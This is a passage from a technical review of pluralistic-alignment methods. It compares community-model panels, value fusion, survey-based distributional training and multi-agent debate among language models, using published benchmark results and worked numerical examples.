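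The design works even when the main model is a commercial one whose weights are secret, and a developer can add a community by training one more small model. Feng and colleagues estimate that the six community models add only about 10% to the computation required by a main model with 405 billion parameters.

However, the six models may differ less than their labels suggest, because they share a base model and were only lightly trained on their communities' texts. Each went through its texts once, with a learning rate about a hundredth of what is usual for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. In one published example, all six models' comments accept putting an injured animal out of its misery as humane or as a last resort. The main model then added to the final answer an objection that none of the six had raised, that humans have no right to decide when an animal dies.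 Across the main models tested, about a third of the sentences in final answers contained something that none of the comments implied.

### Gains on the original test

The test for Overton answers uses 3,132 situations, such as taking down the online forum 4chan, each with a list of relevant values, such as free speech. A language model wrote the lists and people checked them. For each listed value, a second model judges whether any sentence in the answer implies the value's explanation. Coverage is the share of listed values that pass. This requirement is weaker than OvertonBench's because an answer only has to mention a value.

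Feng and colleagues compared the system with three simpler methods. The plain method gives the main model only the situation, and prompting also asks it to reflect diverse values and perspectives. Routing lets the main model choose one community from short descriptions and read only that community's comment. These are the results for three main models in their instruction-tuned versions:

| Main model | Plain | Prompting | Routing | Modular Pluralism |
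|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.8% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3% | 31.1% | 25.9% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 26.5% | 27.9% | 25.9% | 37.6% |

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement in coverage of 68.5%. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 20% to 33.7% would count as 68.5%. It can't be the gain over the strongest simpler method, because the gains over that method were smaller, though still substantial for most models. Coverage rose by 25% with Llama 3 8B, 28% with Llama 2 13B, 35% with Gemma 7B and 50% with ChatGPT, and fell by about 11% with Llama 2 7B.

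Measured coverage depends heavily on the scoring model. With ChatGPT as the main model, Modular Pluralism covered 29% of values according to one scoring model and 55% according to another. It scored higher than the simpler methods with both, and five human annotators also favoured it when choosing which of two answers better reflected pluralistic values.

A more varied pool raised coverage further. Feng and colleagues trained additional community models on descriptions of cultural norms from different continents. With ChatGPT as the main model, the political pool covered 29.0% of values, the cultural pool 25.8% and a mixture of the two 37.8%. The two kinds of model seem to complement each other, although part of the gain may come from extra attempts if the mixed pool was larger. The mixture was worse at predicting how American groups answer surveys, so adding models that widen coverage can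 make a system less accurate about one population.

Fu and colleagues later rebuilt the system with Qwen3-14B as the main model. It scored 39.2 on average for covering listed perspectives, the same as GPT-5.4 when prompted for several perspectives. GPT-5.4 scored about 2 points higher on questions with five to eight listed perspectives, while the rebuilt system scored about 2.5 points higher on questions with nine or more, so a panel of small models may be most useful when there are many views to cover. But a single 8-billion-parameter model that Fu and colleagues trained for coverage scored 47.2, although it had the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test.

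### The same community models on health questions

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, tested the same community models on health. Their benchmark includes 1,649 situations for Overton answers, such as refusing a vaccine, with about seven listed values each. They used the same scoring method as Feng and colleagues and eight main models. The results for four of these, again in their instruction-tuned versions, show prompting ahead each time:

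| Main model | Plain | Prompting | Modular Pluralism | Sentences per answer, prompting | Sentences per answer, Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8% | 22.9% | 15.4% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9% | 27.4% | 24.5% | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 22.2% | 17.9 | 9.0 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 11.6 | 5.2 |

Shetty and colleagues write that prompting and the plain method both beat Modular Pluralism with all eight main models, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. But in their own figures, prompting won 14 of the 16 comparisons and the plain method won 13. Modular Pluralism beat both with the base version of Llama 3 8B and with the older OpenAI model that stood in for a base version of ChatGPT. It also beat the plain method, but not prompting, with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B.

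The switch to health questions explains only part of the decline. With Llama 2 13B as the main model, Feng and colleagues reported coverage of 29.4% on their general test, while Shetty and colleagues found 14.8% on health. But Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) got only 22.2% when they reran the general test in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*. So about half of the drop also appears on the original questions, and differences in set-up are a more likely cause of that half than health. The rerun score is also slightly lower than that of the strongest simpler method in the original test, which covered about 23%.

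Answer length also distorts the comparison, because prompted answers are longer and each extra sentence is another chance to imply a listed value. For six of the eight instruction-tuned models, Modular Pluralism covered more of the listed values per sentence than prompting did. But dividing by length overcorrects, because the first few sentences of an answer usually mention the most obvious values and later ones add less. A better comparison would give both methods the same word limit.

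### From six comments to one answer

Shetty and colleagues also scored the comments themselves. Together, the six comments covered 47.8% of the listed values, more than any final answer in the study, but the instruction-tuned main models' summaries covered only 15% to 25%. Coverage was therefore lost during summarising, and the summaries usually covered fewer values than the same model's answers to a simple prompt.

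For a situation with seven listed values, ChatGPT's results imply that the comments would cover about 3.3 of them, the summary 1.3 and a prompted answer 2.3. Of the 5.7 values missing from the summary, about 3.7 were not in the comments ChatGPT received, and ChatGPT left out at least 2 that were. The comparison favours the comments because six of them can easily run to 30 sentences. But even if their true coverage is somewhat lower, the summary omits much of it.

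The results on health may be poor because the communities are irrelevant to the subject, the community models are too small, or the summary omits their views. The first explanation has some support, since there is little reason to expect models trained on partisan news to cover medical ethics. When the situation was donating a kidney despite having only one, none of the six models mentioned religious belief or the donor's autonomy, while prompted ChatGPT mentioned cultural and religious beliefs.

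But choosing more relevant members hardly helped. Replacing the political models with cultural ones raised the coverage of final answers by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. Shetty and colleagues also replaced the community models with ordinary Mistral-7B models playing roles such as patient or community health worker. Comments from six of these models covered 44.2% of values, slightly less than the original six comments, and comments from ten covered 49.4%. Community training therefore seems to add little to the pool beyond what role prompts can provide.

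Model size doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Zhong and colleagues replaced the community models with invented characters, each with its own values and stake in the case. Switching the model that wrote the characters' comments from one with 7 billion parameters to the much larger DeepSeek-V3 raised the coverage of final answers for three main models and lowered it for four. Adding more than three characters made little difference. With Qwen2.5-7B as the main model, coverage was 38.0% with one character, 43.7% with three and 44.3% with six.

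Summarising therefore causes the largest loss that a developer could readily reduce. Feng and colleagues found that only 51.2% of comments were reflected in the final answer. That figure overstates how much survives, because a comment making five points counts as present if the answer keeps one of them. Part of the problem may be the wording of the instructions. The main model is told to comment on the situation with the help of the passages, but not to include every view in them, whereas the prompting method includes an explicit request for diverse values. Using the same request in both methods would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

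Summaries of real people's opinions lose unusual views too. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on American tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented people who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap in scores reached 0.08 on tariffs, which corresponds to about 0.6 points on the human raters' five-point scale, and was about 0.02 on AI. Randomly chosen groups showed a gap of at most 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the difference. The scores came from a trained model and correlate only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), but the bias is hard to dismiss because it appeared in every model's summaries.

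A short text can cover a range of views. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), simulated Swiss lawmakers deliberated on 12 projects that went to a popular vote, and a language model wrote statements meant to bridge their views. Although limited to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), the statements generally covered more of the opinion clusters within a party than the party's own press release did. Press releases are a weak baseline because parties usually write them to present a single position, and the clusters consist of simulated lawmakers. Still, the result suggests that the instruction given to the model matters as much as the length of the text.

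### Choosing one community

Routing avoids the summary, but the answer then depends on whether the right member exists and whether the main model can find it. Feng and colleagues tested this by asking whether a particular value supports a situation, opposes it or could do either. Shetty and colleagues ran a similar test on health. The share of correct answers with ChatGPT as the main model was:

| Method | General situations | Health situations |
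|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Prompting | 65.9% | 69.8% |
| Choose a community from its description | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Read all six comments, then choose one | 73.0% | 47.0% |

Choosing a community from its description did worse than consulting none. A description such as "right-leaning news" gives little indication of whether that community would have useful comments on autonomy or loyalty, and the main model never sees comments from the five it doesn't choose. Reading the comments first helped considerably on general situations, though part of that gain may come from an extra instruction to comment on the requested value, which the routing method didn't include.

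On health, even reading all the comments first left accuracy about 20 points below the plain method. If none of the six comments addresses the requested value, even the best one is irrelevant, and giving the main model an irrelevant comment can be worse than giving it none. A router should therefore be able to reject every member and let the main model answer alone.

### Fusing moral outlooks into one claim

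A more elaborate method splits the members' answers into separate claims and looks for the claim that fits several outlooks. Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion*, tuned five copies of one 12-billion-parameter model to favour authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For each question, the system works as follows:

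1. Each of the five models writes an answer.
2. GPT-4.1 nano splits the answers into short moral claims, which go into a common pool.
3. A classifier gives every claim five scores, one for how well it fits each value.
4. A fusion rule combines the scores for two or more values and picks the top claim. There are 26 such combinations of values.
5. A language model turns the chosen claim into an answer to the question.

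Wu and colleagues tried four fusion rules. One averages the scores, another averages the ranks, and the other two are weighted versions of these. The weighted average of scores gives more weight to values whose scoring pattern differs most from the rest, while the weighted average of ranks gives those values less weight. An invented example about a child who has broken a family rule shows what averaging scores does:

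| Claim | Score for care | Score for authority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort the child | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Explain the rule gently | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Enforce the rule | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The rule selects the compromise, so the answer includes neither the top-ranked claim for care nor the one for authority. Like a majority vote, a rule that returns one claim can cover only one view, however many outlooks are pooled.

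The weights also depend on an odd measure of diversity. Wu and colleagues call it cognitive diversity, but it doesn't measure how the models search a problem or what they want. For n claims, the difference between two values A and B is

√( Σ (f_A(i) − f_B(i))² / (n − 1) ), summed over i from 1 to n

where f_A(i) is the score of the claim that A ranks in i-th place. In the example, care's scores from first place to last are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and authority's are the same. Their measured diversity is therefore zero, although they rank the claims in opposite orders. In practice the weights made almost no difference to the results.

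The evaluation compares each answer with a single human-revised answer. ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences, rose from 0.138 for the best individual model to 0.169 with fusion. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, rose from 0.866 to 0.885. Simply combining the five original answers scored 0.132 and 0.865, slightly below the best individual model on both.

These gains don't show that fusion helps. For each fusion rule, the researchers compared the top claims from all 26 combinations with the human answer and kept the closest one, but they didn't use the human answer to select the individual models' claims. To isolate the effect of fusion, they would have to choose the combination without looking at the human answer, or use it to choose each individual model's best claim too.

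The metrics also don't measure coverage, and they can penalise it. ROUGE-L balances the share of the answer's words that match the human text against the share of the human text that the answer reproduces. If the human text has 10 words, a 10-word answer that matches 4 of them scores 0.40. A 40-word answer that matches 8 scores 0.32, because most of its words don't match. The answer would lose points for those extra words even if they presented other legitimate views. Most of the human answers contain only one or two moral ideas, so a system that gave all five outlooks would probably score badly.

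### Averaging communities or training on surveys

Modular Pluralism's best results on health came from averaging its community models' probabilities, which involves no summary that could drop a view. On poll questions, this average was closer to the real distribution of answers than any simpler method with six of the eight instruction-tuned models. The same community models usually did worse than prompting when a main model summarised their responses, which fits the idea that the summary causes much of the shortfall.

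But the averages may have gained mainly by being less certain. Instruction tuning sharpens a model's probabilities, so spreading them more evenly brings the model closer to a divided population. ChatGPT's entropy, a measure of that spread, rose from 0.32 to 1.06 with Modular Pluralism on the distributional part of the health test. To show that the communities contribute real information, a researcher would have to compare the average with a single model adjusted to have the same entropy.

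Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, ran this kind of control for a different method, with the small Llama 3.2 1B. Jo compared the model's answers to American survey questions with people's answers, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of options, for the two to match. The original model's average distance was 0.22. Adjusting the temperature, a single number that makes all the model's probabilities more or less even, reduced this to 0.17 without any information about communities.

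Jo also objects that averaging assumes each community model represents its community well, which is "a strong and difficult-to-test assumption". A model trained on right-leaning posts may reflect the people who post most, or mostly reflect Mistral-7B. An accurate average wouldn't show that each model represents its community well, because one model's exaggeration can cancel another's.

The objection is strong, but surveys make a partial test possible. A researcher could give the right-leaning model questions that Republicans and Democrats have answered and check whether its answers are closer to those of Republicans. Feng and colleagues ran a similar test on the whole system, asking it to answer as a member of a particular group. With ChatGPT as the main model, the system chose the group's most common answer 56% of the time, compared with 53% for ChatGPT alone. This is only modest evidence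 that the community models represent their communities faithfully, and it doesn't test any of those models separately.

Jo's alternative is to train on the survey results themselves. For each question, let P(v) be the share of people who chose option v and Q(v) the probability the model gives it. Training minimises

−Σ P(v) · log Q(v), summed over the options

which is lowest when Q equals P. On one question about education spending, 53.8% of people called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% opposed it. A model that matches these shares has a loss of about 1.03 (with natural logarithms). One that puts 97% on "top priority" and 1% on each other option has a loss of about 2.14, although it predicts the majority answer correctly. Liu and colleagues found that tuning on a mixture of two groups' majority answers exaggerated the larger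 group's views, and training on full shares directly penalises that kind of exaggeration.

After training, the average distance was 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen. The trained model beat using one temperature for all questions. Choosing the best temperature for each question did slightly better than the trained model, at 0.11, but requires knowing the survey results in advance. Jo's claim that training is better than adjusting the temperature is therefore true only when all questions share one temperature.

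Training on one topic, such as politics or religion, also improved the match on nearly every other topic. Jo attributes this to links between topics, and some of the largest gains fit that explanation. For example, training on questions about COVID improved the match on questions about trust in institutions. But training on any survey may also teach a model to spread its probability more evenly, which would help on every topic. Comparing these gains with the gains from a temperature adjustment would show how much the links between topics contribute.

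Open-ended questions were harder. Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people respond to prompts such as naming something people read besides books. The model produced none of the people's answers on about 30% of questions before training, and on about 20% of new questions afterwards. Matching how many people choose each of a fixed set of options is much easier than coming up with the options, which an Overton answer requires first.

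The training also had side effects. The model trained on opinion surveys did worse on a test of general knowledge. Spreading probability more evenly across the answers can't alone explain this, since it doesn't change which answer is most likely. The model trained on *Family Feud* cut off about a third of its short stories and left out the punchlines of jokes. A developer could avoid such damage by leaving the main model unchanged and using a separate survey-trained model only to estimate how many people hold each view. The main model would still need another source for the views and the reasons behind them.

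## Debate between models with different values

A vote or a summary combines answers that the models wrote separately. In a debate, the models read one another's answers and can change their own before anything is combined. Most debates follow four steps:

1. Each model answers the question on its own.
2. A program shows each model the other models' answers and reasons.
3. Each model writes a new answer, which may repeat or revise its last one. Steps 2 and 3 can be repeated for several rounds.
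4. A vote, a judge model or a summarising model turns the last answers into a final one.

Debate is meant to improve models' answers by letting one model supply a fact or argument that the others missed. But models may also shift towards each other's answers simply because they have seen them.

### Convergence without new information

Suppose three models rate how strictly schools should limit phones, from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete ban). In each round, every model moves its rating halfway to the group's average.

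| | Positions | Spread | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 20, 50, 80 | 60 | 50 |
| After round 1 | 35, 50, 65 | 30 | 50 |
| After round 2 | 42.5, 50, 57.5 | 15 | 50 |

The debate doesn't change the average, so if the right answer were 60, the average would miss it by 10 before and after. A typical model gets closer to 60, but only by moving toward an average that a program could have calculated from the first answers.

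Debate on a question of values can leave fewer groups of people represented. Suppose people fall into three groups, whose answers to the question are 20, 50 and 80 on a numerical scale, and a model represents a group if its answer is within 10 points of the group's. The models' first answers cover all three groups, but after one round of debate they cover only the group at 50.

The example is a simple case of DeGroot's model of opinion, in which people repeatedly average their views with those of others. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people stay partly attached to their first opinion. If each language model in the example always took the midpoint between its first position and the group's current average, the three would settle at 35, 50 and 65, a spread of 30. Real debates can also contain new arguments, which may move the average. Experiments therefore have to test how much language models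 converge and whether they learn anything in the process.

### Debate compared with voting

The simplest test of debate is whether a vote after it beats a vote on the models' first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran this test in *Debate or Vote* with five copies of a small model, using three communication patterns and three debate lengths, on seven benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and knowledge.

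| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine kinds of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the gap between debate and voting comes from a single arithmetic test. Without that test, the best debate and the vote both score about 73%. Debate did no better than voting with or without the test.

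Choi and colleagues explain this with a theorem. In their model of debate, an agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and picks each answer with a probability proportional to its tally. Each time it receives an answer from another agent, it adds one to that answer's tally. Suppose an agent starts with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it is right with probability 0.6. It then receives five answers from equally accurate agents. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the tallies become 6 and 4 and the probability stays at 0.6. In a single debate, the probability may rise to 0.7 if four of the five answers are right or fall to 0.5 if only two are, but these changes cancel out on average.

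A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. If pᵢ is agent i's probability of giving the right answer, the theorem says that

expected pᵢ after a round = pᵢ before it

provided that the agents whose answers i sees have an average probability equal to pᵢ.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. This rules out the main supposed benefit of debate, that a good argument persuades more than a bad one. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, and the agents' average accuracy in those experiments did stay almost flat from round to round.

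Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even when each agent's accuracy stays the same, because it can remove the independence that makes voting useful. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. If debate leads them all to the same answer without making any of them more accurate, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Choi and colleagues improved debate by sometimes making agents follow the previous round's majority. In five-round debates between Qwen agents, this raised average accuracy from 71% to 76%, about the same as a plain vote. The same change would be a mistake on a question of values, because it would remove minority views sooner.

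In one of the seven benchmarks, the task is to pick which of two answers people preferred. Debate beat voting on this benchmark in half of the set-ups, but all the scores were between 44% and 54%, about the same as guessing.

### Mixing different models

Copies of one model can add little to one another's answers, so debate might help a mixed group more. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten groups of three, drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, on three benchmarks. In 21 of the 30 comparisons, a vote after two rounds of debate was less accurate than a vote on the first answers, although many of the differences are small enough to be chance.

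The largest drop was on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, where the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. But a group with one agent of each kind improved from 58% to 63% on the same test. Whether mixing models helps or hurts therefore depends on which models are in the group and on the task.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling them that they would be paid only for correct answers didn't make this less common. A model tuned to a minority's values will often be alone in the same way, and if it switches to the others' answer, the pool loses a view that no other model supplies. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes the same problem for factual questions, where debate can expose errors but can also suppress a minority that is right.

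Changing which answers agents read may help protect minority positions on questions of value. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) passes on only answers that disagree with one another, so that agents don't read the majority's answer several times. This consistently improved results on reasoning benchmarks, especially in larger groups, but it wasn't tested on questions of value.

### Debates about social norms

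Debate has had more success on questions about culture. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) used NormAd-ETI, a set of about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model has to decide whether the behaviour in a story follows a local norm, violates it or does neither. In an invented example, a guest violates the norm of taking off shoes at the door by walking in with them on.

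The researchers tested all 21 possible pairs of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each pair, both models answered, commented on each other's answer and then gave a final answer. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, read the debate and decided.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model that isn't told the norm | 48.6% |
| One model that is told the norm | 66.9% |
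| The same, after reflecting on its own answer | 68.9% |
| Each debater's own final answer | 71.7% |
| The pair's decision, with Gemma 2 27B settling disagreements | 76.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B alone, told the norm | 79.2% |

Debate improved the models' own answers by about 5 points, compared with 2 points for reflection, so reading another model's comments helped. The pairs' decisions were also much better than those of their better members (68.6% on average). But part of this gain came from the larger model, which did better alone than 19 of the 21 pairs did with its help.

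Debate seems mainly to have spread right answers that one of the models already had. When the two models answered separately, at least one was right on 81.9% of stories. After debate, the models averaged 69.1% and 74.2% accuracy, and both were right on 63.7% of stories, so at least one was right on 69.1 + 74.2 − 63.7 = 79.6%. That is slightly lower than before debate, but the models agreed on the right answer far more often, which made it easier to give as a final answer.

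Ki and colleagues also measured parity, which is a model's accuracy for one cultural group of countries divided by its accuracy for English-speaking countries. Telling a model the norm raised average parity from 0.905 to 0.960, and debate raised it further to 0.972, a small gain by comparison. Orthodox Europe had one of the largest gains from debate, from 0.931 to 0.950.

These results are weak evidence about coverage of values, because every story has one labelled answer for its country. A pair of models could score 100% without ever showing a disagreement within a country. If a fifth of people in that country ignore the custom about shoes, an answer that expresses their view counts as wrong. The prompt also states the norm, so the task is closer to applying a rule than to knowing what people in a country believe.

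### Cultural personas that seek common ground

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a debate among five personas on open questions about food, festivals, manners and daily life. The personas are an urban planner in Amsterdam, a student from Guangzhou, a health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. All five run on the same model, such as GPT-4o, so only their prompts differ.

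Each persona first answers from its own culture's perspective. In the second round, it reads the other answers and revises its own, with the instruction to seek common ground while reserving differences. It does this by turning culture-specific details into general principles and summarising what the cultures share. A final step merges the five revised answers.

The main measure is the share of answers that language models, acting as judges, rate as favouring no particular culture. For GPT-4o on 100 English questions, debate raised this share from 47.6% to 57.6%, averaged over eight judge models. When judges with cultural personas voted instead, it rose from 69% to 86%, with ties counted as "no bias". The eight judge models disagreed widely about the debate's answers, with one rating 99% of them as unbiased and another only 11%.

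Tan and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time and scored the results with a single judge model:

| Version | Answers judged unbiased |
|---|---|
| One round, so no exchange | 53% |
| Full method, two rounds | 80% |
| Full method without the common-ground instruction | 61% |
| Three rounds | 64% |

Most of the gain depends on the instruction to look for common ground. A summarising model given the same instruction might achieve much of the gain without any debate, and testing this would be a useful comparison. Tan and colleagues suggest that the third round of debate did worse because it removed cultural detail.

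An answer can also be unbiased without covering much. Asked what to serve at a wedding, a model could reply "a generous meal that guests can share", which favours no culture without describing any actual custom. A list of dishes from five cultures could be equally unbiased and would cover far more, but the measure would give both answers the same score. The method doesn't always remove such details, since one published answer names dishes including mansaf from Jordan and ugali from East Africa. But an instruction to turn details into general principles makes vaguer answers more likely.

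### Which model gives way

Moral dilemmas come closer to a real conflict of values. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, selecting those that commenters disagreed on most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated them in pairs for up to four rounds. Each model could blame the poster, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information.

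When both models answered at the same time, one usually changed its verdict far more often than the other. In debates with Claude, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on 3.1% of dilemmas, while Claude changed its own on 28.2%. In debates with Gemini, the rates were 0.6% for GPT-4.1 and 41.2% for Gemini. When the models reached agreement, they therefore tended to settle on GPT-4.1's verdict, and GPT-4.1's first verdict had blamed the other party in the dilemma in about 80% of cases.

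The outcome of the phone example also changes if the model at 20 never moves while the other two keep moving halfway to the group's average. All three end up at 20, so the average falls from 50 to 20 without any new argument. When models with different values debate, the final answer may therefore reflect the model most resistant to changing its answer, whatever share of people it represents.

GPT-4.1 was much more likely to go along with other models when the models answered in turn. With Claude first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round. With the order reversed, about 40% did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each earlier verdict in a round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or almost no effect, for Claude. GPT-4.1 seems to have readily copied other models when giving its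 first verdict, then kept to that verdict. Collecting every model's first answer before the models see each other's answers avoids this copying.

The models' reasons converged as well. Another language model labelled the values in each explanation, choosing up to five from a list of 48. The overlap between the two models' values rose by 30% to 60% in debates that began with a disagreement and ended in agreement, but by only 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. A model may have adopted the other's values and changed its verdict as a result, or it may have changed its verdict first and then borrowed the reasons that went with it. In both cases, the final explanations vary less than the first ones.

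Newer models may change their positions less. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling debate 50 questions from international opinion surveys in groups of two or three. Each group consisted of copies of one model, different models from one family, or models from different families. In every kind of group, members' final choices matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

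This doesn't show that disagreements persist after debate, because many members agreed from the start and had no reason to switch. In one example, both models completely rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Even without instructions about tone, members strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered. A better estimate would count only the questions on which members' first choices differed.

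### Losing positions and facts

Prompts can create the initial disagreement that such groups lack. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 agents personas with positions on a contested topic, balanced evenly between the two sides. All the agents in a group ran on the same small model, and they discussed the topic for ten rounds. For comparison, the same agents worked alone, each rereading and rewriting only its own previous answer.

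The comparison with solo agents matters because agents working alone lost 44% of the variance in their positions on average, just from answering repeatedly. Discussion usually reduced the variance further, and groups ended with less of it than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs.

The groups also did not generally meet in the middle, unlike the models in the phone example. In 53 runs, every agent that still had a position ended on the same side, even though the two sides had started out equal. One likely reason is that all the agents inherit the same lean from their shared model. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *The Deliberative Illusion* that final positions stayed close to what the underlying model already favoured.

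Value tuning may keep a model to its position better than a persona prompt does, as it did when Liu and colleagues told their tuned models to switch sides. But that test used a single instruction, not ten rounds of argument, and none of the agents in these two studies had been tuned to hold their assigned positions.

Facts can disappear along with positions. Wan and colleagues divided the facts of each case among several agents, gave each agent a yes-or-no position, and tracked which facts their answers still contained. They paid particular attention to critical facts, whose omission could change how someone judges the case. A score of 1 means that the agents' latest answers together contain all of these facts. The scores after three rounds in which every agent read every other agent's answers were:

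| Model | Ethical dilemmas | News issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Before the debate, all the scores were 1.00 or just below. Some of the loss would probably occur without discussion, since agents that repeatedly rewrite an answer may shorten it. A solo comparison like the one Fadel and colleagues used would show how much. Still, a summariser that reads only the last round will miss facts and views that were in the first answers.

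### Agreement or a record of disagreement

A debate can stop when the models agree, or it can end with a report of what they still disagree about. The figures from Sachdeva and van Nuenen show how much this choice matters. The table counts how many of the 1,000 dilemmas would have an answer with two different verdicts:

| What the final answer presents | Claude and GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
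| One verdict, with a judge settling any remaining disagreement | 0 | 0 |
| Both verdicts if the models still disagree at the end | 94 | 174 |
| Both verdicts if the models disagreed at the start | 339 | 464 |

Reporting the disagreement that remains after a debate is better than forcing the models to agree, but it captures less than half of their initial disagreement. Since people also disagreed about these dilemmas, many of the verdicts the models abandoned were probably held by some of them.

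Debate should resolve disagreements that come from factual mistakes. Suppose one model blames a woman for not repaying a loan from her brother, and another points out that the money was a gift. If the first model withdraws its criticism, the answer becomes more accurate. But if it still thinks she should have helped her brother when he later needed money, the models disagree about what family members owe each other, and the final answer should include that disagreement while correcting the mistake about the loan.

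Fadel and colleagues tested a method that makes a similar distinction. When an agent changes its private position, a judge model labels the change by whether the agent gave a reason or merely followed the group, and the method discounts changes that merely followed the group. This and two other methods kept more variance than ordinary discussion in most runs, but they mostly delayed the loss of variance by about one round. Saving the agents' first answers is a simpler and more reliable protection, because later rounds can't erase them.

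When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told models to value consensus as much as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often. Telling them to focus on convincing their opponent made them change their verdicts less often and agree less often.

A report of disagreement should list the models' positions rather than rely on their statements about whether they agree. In Qian's debates, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with only 10% to 19% under hostile ones, but the models' choices on the survey questions hardly changed. The tone of the instructions could therefore make a divided panel look united or a united panel look divided.

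## Asking one model for several viewpoints

A panel of models can cover more views than a single model's answer simply because it gives more answers. On OvertonBench, eight answers from eight models covered far more viewpoints than any one of them, but eight answers from one model might have done as well. A panel should therefore be compared with one model that is told to give the same number of answers and make them differ. This baseline is easy to run because it needs no extra training and the model can write all its answers in response to one prompt.

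### Four answers from one prompt

To get four answers from a model, a program usually sends it the same request four times. Each answer is independent of the others, so if the model nearly always gives a secular answer, all four will usually be secular. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who found that 21 models lean towards the same values, tested an alternative they call negatively correlated sampling. They ask one model, in a single prompt, to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model can see its earlier answers as it writes each new one, so an answer of one kind makes another of the same kind less likely.

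In one example, a user is procrastinating and wants to chat. When GPT-4o answered four separate times, it agreed to chat each time and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one welcomed the chance for human connection, one offered to talk through the task, one suggested working for just five minutes, and one pointed out that life isn't all about productivity.

Averaged across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. Neither value appears in the prompt. Making the output more random did not reliably have the same effect.

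The negative correlation that gives the method its name can explain only a small part of these gains. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability q, four independent answers include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴. If the model spread its traditional answers out as much as possible, that probability would be 4q, up to a maximum of 1. This is never more than 1.46 times the probability for independent answers, so spreading alone could raise 15% to at most 22%, and 30% to at most 44%. The rest of the gain must come from the model giving traditional answers more often. Reaching 60% with independent answers would take at least 23 of them instead of four.

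Some evidence also suggests that people want the answers a model gives only on request. In the survey of 15,000 people, Llama 3.3 wrote all the options, including those expressing opposite values. Participants chose one of the three alternatives over Llama's default answer 39% of the time in the United States and 65% of the time in India. Random choices would have produced 75%, so the default was popular, but many people preferred another answer from the same model.

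### Training data from one model or from 21

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether answers sampled in this way make better training data. A model can learn to prefer traditional answers only if some of the answers it learns from are more traditional than others. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers took about 5,500 requests from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values.
2. They prepared three versions of the dataset. One had separately sampled answers from Llama 3.3 70B, one had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one had sets of four answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together.
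3. A judge based on GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that best expressed a target value.
4. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices. The same judge then compared each trained model with its original version on 608 new requests.

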